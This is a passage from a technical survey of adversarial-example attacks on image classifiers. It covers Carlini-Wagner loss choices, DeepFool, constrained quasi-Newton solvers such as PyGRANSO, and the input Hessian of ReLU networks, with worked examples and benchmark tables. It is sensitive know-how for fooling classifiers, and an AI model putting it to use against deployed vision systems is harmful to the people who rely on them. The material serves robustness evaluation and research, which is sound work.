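With the logit margin, every $c$ above 0.04 gives exactly the smallest perturbation. Cross-entropy gives it only at $c = 0.08$. At larger values, the optimizer enlarges the perturbation to make the model more confident in the target.

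For deep networks trained on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that their attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but with larger perturbations. They attribute the larger perturbations to greedy early steps, since with a large $c$ gradient descent mostly ignores distance and follows the steepest decrease in loss. Their attack therefore searches for the smallest $c$ that works. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best over all values of $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

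### Losses and pixel bounds

L-BFGS-B handles pixel bounds itself, but most optimizers for deep learning do not. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways around this:

- Projection takes an ordinary step and then clips every value to between 0 and 1. This can confuse optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next.
- Clipping inside the loss lets the variables go out of range and clips them only when the network reads them. A value that has strayed far out of range then has a zero derivative and may never come back.
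- A change of variables sets $x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w_i + 1)$ and optimizes over $w$, which can take any value.

The change of variables makes nearly black and nearly white pixels move slowly at first, because the derivative of $x'_i$ with respect to $w_i$ is $2x'_i(1 - x'_i)$. This is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.01. A pixel at exactly 0 would need an infinite $w_i$, so Carlini and Wagner stretch the range slightly.

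They ran every loss with every treatment of the bounds on 1,000 random MNIST instances. The table gives the mean distortion of successful attacks for random target labels, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

| Loss | Change of variables | Clipping inside the loss | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 5.21 | 4.11 |
| Margin between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
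| Shortfall of target probability below 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Logit margin | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Smoothed logit margin | 3.53 | 4.14 | 3.43 |

The loss mattered a great deal, but the change of variables made almost no difference, since plain projection did slightly better with the logit margin. Cross-entropy was the worst only among the losses that always succeeded, although Carlini and Wagner call it the worst of all seven. The figures in this table are probably squared distances, because elsewhere they report a mean L2 distance of 1.76 for their attack on MNIST with random targets, and 1.76 squared is 3.1. If so, cross-entropy's changes were about 12% longer than those of the logit margin, not 25%.

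Losses built on probabilities fail because no single $c$ suits the whole search. The gradient of the target class's probability $p_t$ contains the factor $p_t(1-p_t)$. If $p_t$ starts at one in a million, this factor grows from about $10^{-6}$ to 0.25 at the class boundary, so a $c$ large enough to start the search is about 250,000 times too large at the boundary. For the loss in the third row, the average $c$ was indeed about a million. Logits change almost linearly along the path from the original image to the adversarial one, so a loss based on them avoids this problem.

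Carlini and Wagner extend the explanation to cross-entropy, but it fits less well there because targeted cross-entropy has a usable gradient from the start. Its perturbations may instead be longer because minimizing it also needlessly lowers the scores of classes that were never close to having the highest score.

### How much of the gain came from the optimizer

The choice of solver probably has little effect on the size of the perturbation found. Carlini and Wagner tried gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, which scales each variable's step by the recent size of its gradient. They report that all three gave "identical-quality solutions" and that Adam was much faster than the other two. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 iterations.

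Their results tables have no column for L-BFGS, but they did run it on networks trained with defensive distillation. That test is the closest thing to a controlled experiment. Defensive distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, here 100, and then removes the division, which raised the typical size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. Earlier attacks had succeeded only 0.5% of the time against such networks, compared with 95% against ordinary ones.

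L-BFGS with cross-entropy failed on the distilled networks because the gradient rounded to zero in single precision. It no longer failed when Carlini and Wagner replaced cross-entropy with their own loss. Dividing the logits by 100 again before computing the cross-entropy also fixed the problem. The attack therefore needed only a different loss, or perhaps just a more careful computation of the old one.

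The gain over the 2013 attack therefore cannot be attributed to Adam. But the experiment doesn't show that L-BFGS is just as good, because Carlini and Wagner give no distances for L-BFGS with the new loss. Their comparison of losses also used far more iterations than Tabacof and Valle's L-BFGS search, with 200,000 per image (10,000 for each of 20 values of $c$) against about 3,000.

The smoothed logit margin is the better choice for the missing comparison. The gradient of the unsmoothed margin jumps at the class boundary, where the solution lies, and that jump would make L-BFGS's curvature estimate very large. Smoothing removes the jump and, judging by the table, has almost no downside.

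### DeepFool: Newton's method without a Hessian

DeepFool dispenses with the penalty altogether. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a classifier with two classes, whose label is the sign of a single function $f(x)$. The class boundary is the set where $f = 0$. Near the current image, $f(x+r) \approx f(x) + \nabla f^\top r$, so the shortest step to the approximate boundary solves

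$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) + \nabla f(x)^\top r = 0.$$

Any such step satisfies $|f| = |\nabla f^\top r| \le \|\nabla f\|_2\,\|r\|_2$, so its length is at least $|f|/\|\nabla f\|_2$. A step along the gradient attains this minimum:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x).$$

DeepFool takes this step, recomputes $f$ and its gradient, and repeats until the label changes.

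In one dimension the formula becomes $r = -f/f'$, which is Newton's method for finding a root. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the general version is Newton's method for one equation in many unknowns, known as the normal flow method. DeepFool solves for where the margin is zero, so it needs the margin's gradient but no Hessian. When Newton's method is used to minimize a loss, it solves for where the loss's gradient is zero, which requires the derivative of that gradient, the Hessian.

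A small example shows both the speed and the weakness. Let $f = x_2 + x_1^2 - 1$ and start at $(1, 1)$, where the gradient is $(2, 1)$ and the first step is $-(0.4, 0.2)$.

| Step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.521 | 0.734 | 0.0062 |
| 3 | 0.518 | 0.731 | 0.00001 |

Three steps reach the boundary almost exactly, at a distance of 0.552 from the start. The nearest boundary point, $(0.590, 0.652)$, is only 0.538 away. The search misses it because each step is the shortest from the current point, regardless of the distance from the original image. In this example $f$ also stays slightly positive, so the label never changes. DeepFool therefore lengthens the final perturbation by 2%.

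With more than two classes, DeepFool computes a distance to each other class by dividing the gap between that class's logit and the current class's logit by the length of the gap's gradient. The closest class may not have the second-highest logit. If one class trails by 2 with a gradient length of 4 and another trails by 3 with a gradient length of 10, the distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so DeepFool moves the input toward the second. Checking every class takes one gradient per class, which is slow with 1,000 classes.

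Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the 2013 attack on four networks. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbation divided by that of the image, and the time per image on a laptop.

| Network | DeepFool size | L-BFGS size | DeepFool time | L-BFGS time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.11 s | over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 s | over 2 s |
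| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 1.1 s | over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.22 s | over 7 s |

The 2013 L-BFGS attack took more than 30 times as long as DeepFool, and its perturbations were 4% to 30% larger. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the slowness to the series of minimizations that the L-BFGS attack requires, while DeepFool usually finished in fewer than three iterations. The difference in size is harder to interpret because DeepFool can use any wrong label, whereas the L-BFGS attack needs a target label, and a poor target makes the perturbation larger. The 2013 attack's loss and penalty also make the perturbation somewhat larger than necessary, whatever optimizer it uses.

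The Carlini-Wagner attack later beat DeepFool by a much larger margin. When it could choose the easiest target, its mean L2 distance was 1.36 against DeepFool's 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner report that their L2 attack is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. The two comparisons can't be reliably combined to rank all three attacks, because they used different networks and different implementations of DeepFool.

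FAB, the smallest-perturbation attack in AutoAttack, belongs to the same family as DeepFool. DeepFool's formula ignores the pixel range, while FAB projects onto the part of the linearized boundary that lies within it.

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) avoids the search over $c$ in another way. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes the attack as alternating between a gradient step on the loss and an adjustment of the perturbation limit, which shrinks while the image remains adversarial. The limit starts at infinity, so it doesn't constrain the first steps. DeepFool, FAB and FMN all use only gradients.

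### Giving the constraint to the solver

Quasi-Newton methods came back into this problem through general-purpose solvers, which accept a nonlinear constraint and need no penalty constant from the user. Foolbox's SLSQP attack, named after sequential least squares programming, was an early example. Rauber and colleagues state its problem as

$$\min_r \|r\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(x+r, t) = l, \quad \text{pixel values within bounds},$$

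where $l$ is a fixed level of the loss. Fixing a level is not quite the same as requiring a label. With cross-entropy, $l = 0.69$ means a target probability of 0.5, which guarantees the label but may be more than necessary, since with ten classes a target can win with little more than 0.1. Rauber and colleagues published no results for the attack.

PyGRANSO, a solver for PyTorch, is more ambitious. Liang, Mitchell and Sun (2022), in *NCVX*, describe it as a port of an earlier MATLAB program, with automatic gradients and support for graphics processors. It uses BFGS, the full-matrix method of which L-BFGS is the memory-saving version, within sequential quadratic programming. At each iteration it replaces the problem with a simpler one, made of a quadratic objective and linear constraints. If $F$ is the objective and every constraint has the form $c_j \le 0$, the step $d$ solves

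$$\min_{d,\,s} \; \mu\,(F + \nabla F^\top d) + \sum_j s_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^\top B\,d \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_j + \nabla c_j^\top d \le s_j, \quad s_j \ge 0.$$

The matrix $B$ is the BFGS estimate of the curvature of the objective and constraints together. Each $s_j$ measures how far the step would still violate constraint $j$, and $\mu$ weights the objective against those violations. If the step does too little to satisfy the constraints, PyGRANSO lowers $\mu$ and solves again. This adjustment replaces the outer search over $c$. PyGRANSO then sets the step length with a line search and updates $B$ using the new gradients.

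In the DeepFool example, the quadratic subproblem adds a correction toward the nearest boundary point, which DeepFool misses. We minimize the squared distance from $(1,1)$ subject to $f \le 0$, with $\mu = 1$, full-length steps and $B = 2I$, the exact Hessian of the squared distance. The first step is the same as DeepFool's, to $(0.6, 0.8)$, because the squared distance has zero gradient at the starting point. On the second step, the distance term moves the iterate along the boundary to $(0.587, 0.656)$, within 0.005 of the nearest boundary point. A real run would take longer because BFGS has to estimate $B$ from successive steps.

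### Folding thousands of constraints into a few

Images are awkward for such a solver because every pixel value brings two bounds. A CIFAR-10 image has 6,144 of them, and an L-infinity limit adds as many again. Each one enlarges the quadratic subproblem. Liang and colleagues therefore combine all the pixel bounds into one constraint:

$$\left\|\max(-x',\,0)\right\|_2^2 + \left\|\max(x'-1,\,0)\right\|_2^2 \le 0,$$

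or rather the square root of the left-hand side. For instance, if one value is 1.03, another is −0.04 and the rest are in range, the combined violation is 0.05. The allowed images are exactly the same as before. They call the result PyGRANSO with constraint-folding, or PWCF.

The folded function has a kink where the violation reaches zero. Many solvers require smooth functions, but PyGRANSO only requires them to be differentiable almost everywhere. It can therefore also handle ReLU networks, whose units switch abruptly between zero and a linear response.

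L-infinity distances needed more care because the gradient of the largest change involves only the pixel that changed most, so an optimizer that follows it adjusts one or a few pixels at a time. To avoid this, Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold, which they gradually lowered. PWCF instead writes the limit as separate bounds on every pixel and folds those bounds. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) shows one CIFAR-10 run in which only the folded version finished within ten minutes.

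PyGRANSO also needs a stopping test. For a smooth function without constraints, the gradient approaches zero near a minimum, but this fails when the minimum is at a kink. The slope of $|x|$, for example, is −1 or +1 however close $x$ is to zero. PyGRANSO therefore collects gradients from recent iterations and looks for the weighted average, including the constraints' gradients, that gives the shortest step. For $|x|$, the slopes −1 and +1 average to zero, which indicates a minimum. The solver stops when the length of this shortest step and the constraint violation are both below set tolerances.

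Liang and colleagues set both tolerances at 0.01 in their speed tests. That is loose for an L-infinity limit of 0.03, because a pixel could change by 0.04 without exceeding the tolerance. Anyone using the solver should clip the final image to the allowed set and check its label again.

### How the solver compares with APGD and FAB

PWCF with the margin loss roughly matches APGD on the maximum-loss problem. The table gives the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks in percent, where lower means a stronger attack. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

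| Test set, norm and limit | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, margin | PWCF, cross-entropy | PWCF, margin | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1, 12 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 17.93 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 81.81 | 81.06 | 81.99 | 81.02 | 80.77 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 0.03 | 69.44 | 67.71 | 88.71 | 68.20 | 67.26 |
| ImageNet-100, L2, 4.7 | 42.44 | 44.06 | 42.50 | 43.52 | 40.46 |
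| ImageNet-100, L-infinity, 0.016 | 46.78 | 47.54 | 73.92 | 47.72 | 45.12 |

PWCF barely worked with cross-entropy loss under an L-infinity limit. Liang and colleagues suspect poor scaling, in which the gradient of the cross-entropy grows as the attack succeeds and outweighs the constraints. They had already tried to limit this effect by capping the loss at the level above which the predicted label must be wrong, about 2.3 for ten classes.

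Results depend heavily on such settings, as the 2022 workshop version of the work shows. It used the same solver on the same CIFAR-10 network, and robust accuracy under the L-infinity limit was 72.8% with the margin loss and 73.6% with cross-entropy. A year later, the attack was stronger with the margin loss, at 68.2%, but weaker with cross-entropy, at 88.7%. These changes are much larger than any gap between APGD and PWCF with the margin loss.

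Liang and colleagues stress that PWCF and APGD find different adversarial examples, so using both lowers robust accuracy further, though the reduction is small. On CIFAR-10 under the L2 limit, APGD with both losses lowers robust accuracy to 80.92%, and adding PWCF lowers it by another 0.15 points. The largest such reduction in the table is 0.40 points, on ImageNet-100 under the L2 limit. PWCF was also about ten times slower than APGD, and extra APGD restarts in the same time might have found adversarial examples for some of the same images.

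For the smallest-perturbation problem the comparison is with FAB, on 88 images from each test set:

| Test set and norm | FAB, mean distance | PWCF, mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 13.92 | 12.02 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.0298 | 0.0298 |
| ImageNet-100, L1 | 435.4 | 408.1 |
| ImageNet-100, L2 | 6.75 | 6.71 |
| ImageNet-100, L-infinity | 0.028 | 0.029 |

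Only the L1 improvements are clearly larger than chance. Judging by the published spread of the differences, they are more than three standard errors from zero, while the L2 improvements are within one. The L1 result also depends partly on the formulation. When Liang and colleagues gave PyGRANSO the L1 distance directly, without a separate bounded variable for each pixel's change, it found larger perturbations on 17 of 18 images.

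PWCF was faster than FAB on average here, except for L-infinity on CIFAR-10. So a quasi-Newton solver can compete on speed with a gradient attack that also has to handle the network as a constraint.

### What a stopping test is worth

APGD and FAB often stop too early at AutoAttack's default cutoff of 100 iterations for each of five restarts. Liang and colleagues raised the cutoff to 500 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet-100, and some runs may have needed still more. Stopping early does more harm when minimizing the perturbation than when maximizing the loss, because every reduction in distance improves the answer.

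PyGRANSO lets a user see whether a run ended because it met the tolerances or because it ran out of iterations, and continue it in the second case. A run that meets the tolerances has stopped near a stationary point, where small changes to the perturbation no longer help, but a smaller perturbation may still exist.

In one check, Liang and colleagues estimated the smallest perturbation for each of 60 CIFAR-10 images under the unusual L1.5 norm, then ran the maximum-loss attack with limits 20% below and 20% above each estimate. With perfect solvers, robust accuracy would have been 100% at the lower limit and 0% at the higher one, but it was 98.33% and 13%. The attack succeeded on one image that should have had no adversarial example within the lower limit, and it failed at the higher limit on about eight images for which the first solver had already found an adversarial example.

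PyGRANSO's clearest practical benefit is freedom in choosing the distance, because it needs only the distance and its gradient. PGD needs a formula for projecting an image back onto the allowed set, and most distances have no such formula. This matters for perceptual distance, which compares two images by a second neural network's responses to them and is meant to track what people notice.

At a perceptual limit of 0.5 on ImageNet-100, PWCF with the margin loss fooled the classifier on every validation image without exceeding the limit. The best of three specialized attacks succeeded on 97.0%, and another exceeded the limit on 41.6% of images. The smallest perturbations PWCF found were also far below 0.5 on all 85 images tested, which suggests the limit is too loose to be a useful benchmark.

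There is much less reason to switch to PWCF for ordinary L2 and L-infinity attacks. Liang and colleagues say they did not design it to beat the best existing attacks on the standard norms. BFGS, like L-BFGS, also cannot represent negative curvature. In 2022 the developers planned to add symmetric rank-one updates, another quasi-Newton method, partly because these can use negative curvature.

### Exact Hessians, and running several solvers at once

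If the network is smooth and the image small, a solver can use exact second derivatives instead of estimates. Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints* with IPOPT, an interior-point solver that takes Newton-type steps while keeping the variables inside their bounds. They looked for the smallest L1 change to an MNIST digit that gave a target label a probability of at least 0.6. Their networks used tanh or sigmoid units because IPOPT requires functions with continuous second derivatives, and ReLU has no second derivative at zero.

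Whether the method was usable depended on how the network was presented to the solver. When every internal value of the network was a variable, the solver took over three hours for a network with 5 million parameters and failed within a five-hour limit for one with 18 million. With the network treated as a single function and PyTorch supplying the derivatives, it solved the problem for a 274-million-parameter network in 3 seconds on a graphics processor. It took 28 iterations and spent 72% of that time on Hessians.

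Such a large network is manageable because the size of the input Hessian depends on the number of pixels, not parameters. For MNIST it is only 784 by 784. Parker and colleagues' times show that computing exact curvature is practical at this size. They ran no gradient attack for comparison, so their results don't show whether exact curvature finds smaller perturbations.

Current evaluation practice relies more on combining several solvers than on finding the best one. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) run a pool of smallest-perturbation attacks and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image. They plot robust accuracy against perturbation size for these results, then score each attack by how closely its curve approaches this reference curve. They point out that AutoAttack has no comparable way to tell a strong defense from a weak attack.

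They then choose a combination that needs fewer queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. At each step, they add the attack or the extra running time that most reduces the distance to the reference per query. Some attacks received only 100 to 200 of a possible 1,000 queries because running them longer rarely helped. For L2 perturbations, a combination limited to 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566, on 12 of 13 defenses.

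This kind of reference misses different failures from PyGRANSO's stopping test. It can reveal that a run settled at a poor local minimum if another attack in the pool did better. But if every attack in the pool follows gradients, the reference will also miss adversarial examples that gradients don't lead to. One could measure the value of a quasi-Newton attack directly by adding it to the pool and counting the images for which it finds a smaller perturbation than all the other attacks.

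## Computing the curvature of an image classifier's loss

L-BFGS-B and PyGRANSO estimate curvature from successive gradients because exact second derivatives are usually hard to compute. But for image classifiers with ReLU units and cross-entropy loss, which are very common, the input Hessian has a short exact formula that uses only the class probabilities and the gradients of the logits.

### The input Hessian of a ReLU network

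Convolutions and fully connected layers are linear up to a constant, and so is batch normalization (a rescaling step) once training is over. As long as no ReLU unit switches between zero and its linear response, the logits are therefore a linear function of the image:

$$z(x) = Jx + b.$$

$J$ has one row per class, and row $i$ is the logit gradient $\nabla z_i$. Write $p$ for the vector of class probabilities, $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ for the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal, and $e_y$ for the vector with 1 in the correct class's position and 0 elsewhere. The first derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $p - e_y$, and the second is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. The chain rule then gives the derivatives with respect to the pixels:

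$$g = J^\top (p - e_y), \qquad H = J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J + \sum_i (p_i - e_{y,i})\,\nabla^2 z_i.$$

The last sum contains the second derivatives of the logits, which are zero wherever the logits are linear. What remains is

$$H = J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J.$$

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, derive this formula for networks of convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU units. It holds at almost every image, except those where the input to some ReLU is exactly zero. Their theorem does not list max pooling, which some of their test networks use, but the formula still holds almost everywhere because max pooling is also piecewise linear.

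*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) contains the same formula and notes that ordinary automatic differentiation can compute the logit gradients. One backward pass per class is therefore enough to build the whole Hessian, without differentiating twice.

The correct label $y$ appears in the gradient but not in the Hessian $H$, so at a given image $H$ is the same for an untargeted attack and a targeted attack on any class.

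### Its sign and rank

Take a direction $v$ and let $a_i = \nabla z_i^\top v$ be the rate at which logit $i$ changes along it. The curvature of the loss in that direction is

$$v^\top H v = \sum_i p_i a_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i a_i\Big)^2.$$

This is the variance of the logit slopes, weighted by the class probabilities. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same identity to bound the curvature of such a function. A variance is never negative, so $H$ has no negative eigenvalues. Yao and colleagues prove this from the fact that each row of $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ sums to zero, and they use it to justify the solver in their second-order attack. Because $H$ has no negative eigenvalues, the loss within one linear piece always rises at least as much as the gradient predicts.

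The variance is zero when every logit changes at the same rate, because softmax ignores a constant added to all the logits. The rank of $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, and therefore of $H$, is at most $K-1$ for $K$ classes. Yao and colleagues give a valid but slightly looser limit of $K$. On CIFAR-10, at least 3,063 of the 3,072 eigenvalues are exactly zero. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 150,528 input values, at most 999 eigenvalues can be positive.

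### A three-class example

Suppose an image has three pixel values, the correct class has probability 0.8, and two incorrect classes have probability 0.1 each. The logit gradients are $(0, 0, 10)$ for the correct class and $(10, 30, 10)$ and $(10, -30, 10)$ for the incorrect classes.

- Along the first pixel, the slopes are 0, 10 and 10. Their weighted mean is 2 and their weighted mean square is 20, so the curvature is $20 - 2^2 = 16$.
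- Along the second pixel, the slopes are 0, 30 and −30. The mean is 0 and the mean square is 180, so the curvature is 180.
- Along the third pixel, every slope is 10, so the curvature is 0.

The off-diagonal entries cancel, which leaves

$$g = (2, 0, 0), \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 180 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rank is two, as it should be for three classes. The gradient points along the first pixel and misses the second completely, because the two rivals pull that pixel in opposite directions and their pulls cancel. The Hessian squares the slopes, so it does register the second pixel. Here is how far three different directions get, if no unit switches on the way:

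| Direction of the step | Rise in loss over a step of 0.05 | Distance to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the cross-entropy | 0.12 | 0.208 |
| Eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue | 0.24 | 0.069 |
| Gradient of one rival's logit minus the correct logit | 0.27 | 0.066 |

Curvature helps a great deal in this case, but choosing one rival class and following its gradient helps slightly more. A random starting point would also break the tie between the rival classes, and repeated gradient steps would then turn towards whichever was ahead.

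### Where the Hessian has nothing to add

With only two classes, let $d$ be the correct class's logit gradient minus the other's. The formulas reduce to

$$g = -(1 - p_y)\,d, \qquad H = p_y(1 - p_y)\,d\,d^\top.$$

The gradient and the Hessian both depend on the single direction $d$, so the Hessian has rank one and can change only the length of a step, not its direction. Within a linear piece, the network behaves like logistic regression, so the gradient step is the best one under an L2 limit and the sign step is the best one under an L-infinity limit. *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022) covers the same case for a network with a single output.

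A logit margin has no curvature either, because it is the difference between two piecewise linear functions. Its Hessian is zero almost everywhere, so a program that computes second derivatives returns a matrix of zeros. This is a problem for second-order attacks because margins are often the better loss. The rescaled margin in AutoAttack is an exception, since it divides one difference of logits by another. Its Hessian has rank at most two, generally with one positive and one negative eigenvalue.

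Curvature, like the gradient, shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. If the correct class in the three-class example had probability 0.98 and the other two had 0.01 each, the gradient would shrink from 2 to 0.2 and the largest eigenvalue from 180 to 18. With logits of 400, 200 and 100, as in the earlier example of gradient masking, the gradient and the eigenvalue both round to zero in single precision. Computing second derivatives therefore does not help an attack overcome this kind of masking.

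Targeting a class makes the gradient large again, with a length of about 32 in the 0.98 case, but the Hessian stays as small as before. The loss is therefore almost linear at the start of a targeted attack on a confident network, and curvature becomes important only as the image approaches a class boundary.

### Kinks between the linear pieces

This does not make the loss convex, because the Hessian does not capture the change in slope where a ReLU unit switches. Suppose that after moving a distance $t$ in some direction, the rival's logit minus the correct logit is $d(t) = t$ for $t \le 1$ and $d(t) = 1 + 0.2(t-1)$ for $t > 1$. The loss is then $\log(1 + e^{d(t)})$.

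| $t$ | Loss | Slope | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| 1.5 | 1.39 | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.15 | 0.007 |

The second derivative is positive on both pieces, but the slope falls from 0.73 to 0.15 at the kink. The loss is not convex, because its value at $t = 1$ is 1.31, which is above the average of its values at 0 and 2 (1.08). Yao and colleagues warn of the same problem with a staircase function, which is flat almost everywhere but not convex.

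A finite difference can detect the kink. The slope changes by −0.47 between $t = 0.5$ and $t = 1.5$, so an estimate over that distance gives negative curvature, although the exact second derivative is positive at both ends. Both results are correct, but they describe the curvature over different distances. An adversarial perturbation may cross many kinks, in which case the finite difference is probably more useful to an attacker.

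The kinks are also the only places where the boundary between two classes can bend. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) describes that boundary as flat pieces joined at edges and measures its curvature by the angle between neighbouring pieces.

### Smooth activations and transformers

If the units are smooth, the second derivatives of the logits come back into the formula. For a network with one hidden layer and activation function $\sigma$, each logit has the Hessian

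$$\nabla^2 z_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\,\sigma''(u_k^\top x)\,u_k u_k^\top,$$

where $u_k$ holds the weights into hidden unit $k$ and $w_{ik}$ is that unit's weight in logit $i$ (leaving out constant offsets). Every hidden unit can add a direction, so the rank can exceed $K-1$. The weights can have either sign, and the loss multiplies the correct class's term by a negative number and the others by positive ones, so negative eigenvalues are possible. Even a logit margin now has curvature.

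How much curvature this adds depends on the activation. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian is larger when the activation function bends more sharply.

The theorem does not cover transformers, whatever activation they use. An attention layer averages parts of the image with weights that it computes from the image, and layer normalization divides by the standard deviation of the activations. Neither operation is piecewise linear, so the logits are not piecewise linear in the pixels. The term $J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)J$ is still part of the Hessian and still has no negative eigenvalues, but the Hessian also includes a term from the curvature of the logits.

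### Measured curvature and robustness

Yao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with eight different batch sizes (the number of images per training step) and computed the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian for each. Some of their results appear below, with accuracy under FGSM at an L-infinity limit of 0.02.

| Batch size | Largest eigenvalue, training images | Largest eigenvalue, test images | Gradient length, test images | Test accuracy under FGSM |
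|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.69 | 200.7 | 20.4 | 30.4% |
| 32 | 3.43 | 234.5 | 23.6 | 31.2% |
| 128 | 1.41 | 128.1 | 14.0 | 25.2% |
| 512 | 1.97 | 100.0 | 10.4 | 12.9% |
| 2,048 | 5.18 | 240.2 | 18.1 | 3.8% |

Curvature matters in these networks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of L2 length 0.2 on the batch-16 network's test images could add about 4 to the loss through the gradient and another 4 through curvature. That step is within the usual L2 limit of 0.5 for attacks on CIFAR-10.

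The eigenvalues are also 46 to 91 times larger on test images than on training images, across all eight batch sizes. This may be because $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ shrinks towards zero as the networks become more confident. They classify every training image correctly, probably with great confidence, but must be uncertain far more often on test images, where their accuracy is below 80%.

However, smaller eigenvalues did not mean greater robustness. Raising the batch size from 32 to 512 more than halved both the eigenvalue and the gradient length on test images, yet accuracy under attack dropped from 31.2% to 12.9%. On a deeper network, raising the batch size from 256 to 2,048 reduced the test eigenvalue from 704 to 260, and accuracy under attack fell from 38% to 16%. Yao and colleagues suggest that large batches produce less stable class boundaries. Confidence may also be a factor, since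 a more confident network has smaller derivatives at the original image but not necessarily a more distant boundary.

### What adversarial training does to curvature

That result seems to conflict with Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, who found a close link between low curvature and robustness. They took a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, and continued its training for 20 epochs on adversarial examples made with DeepFool. Before and after, they computed all 3,072 eigenvalues at 100 CIFAR-10 test images, using finite differences:

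$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x + hv) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}.$$

The value of $h$ is deliberately finite, to measure how the gradient varies over a neighbourhood and not just at a point. Only a few eigenvalues were large in the original network, and the extra training reduced them sharply.

They also explain why curvature should matter. Suppose the loss must rise by $c$ before the label changes. If the loss is quadratic and the gradient lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue $\nu$, the smallest perturbation has length

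$$\|r\|_2 = \frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}} - 1\right).$$

When the gradient points elsewhere, this is only a lower bound. With $\|g\|_2 = c = 1$, the length is 1 if there is no curvature, 0.62 if $\nu = 2$, and 0.36 if $\nu = 10$. This comparison holds $g$ and $c$ fixed, whereas changing the batch size changes $g$, $c$ and $\nu$ at once, so the results of Yao and colleagues don't contradict it.

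A training experiment provides better evidence than either set of eigenvalues. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalized the change in the gradient over a short step in the direction of its sign, without training on any adversarial examples. Robust accuracy at 8/255 under a 20-step PGD attack was:

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
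| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-18, unmodified | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| WideResNet, unmodified | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |

Gradient masking does not seem to explain the improvement. On the WideResNet, PGD with 100 steps lowered accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was weaker still, lowering it to 44.5%. Reducing curvature over a neighbourhood therefore appears to make a network more robust, even though the largest eigenvalue at the original image poorly predicts which of two networks is more robust.

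For an attacker, the most important result may be that a stronger attack gained little on the flatter network. At a limit of 4/255, the original ResNet-18 had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the adversarial training, it had 61.0% and 56.9%. PGD already fools ordinary networks, which have plenty of curvature, almost every time. Stronger attacks are still needed against adversarially trained networks, but there is much less curvature to exploit there.

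### The gradient already points towards the curved directions

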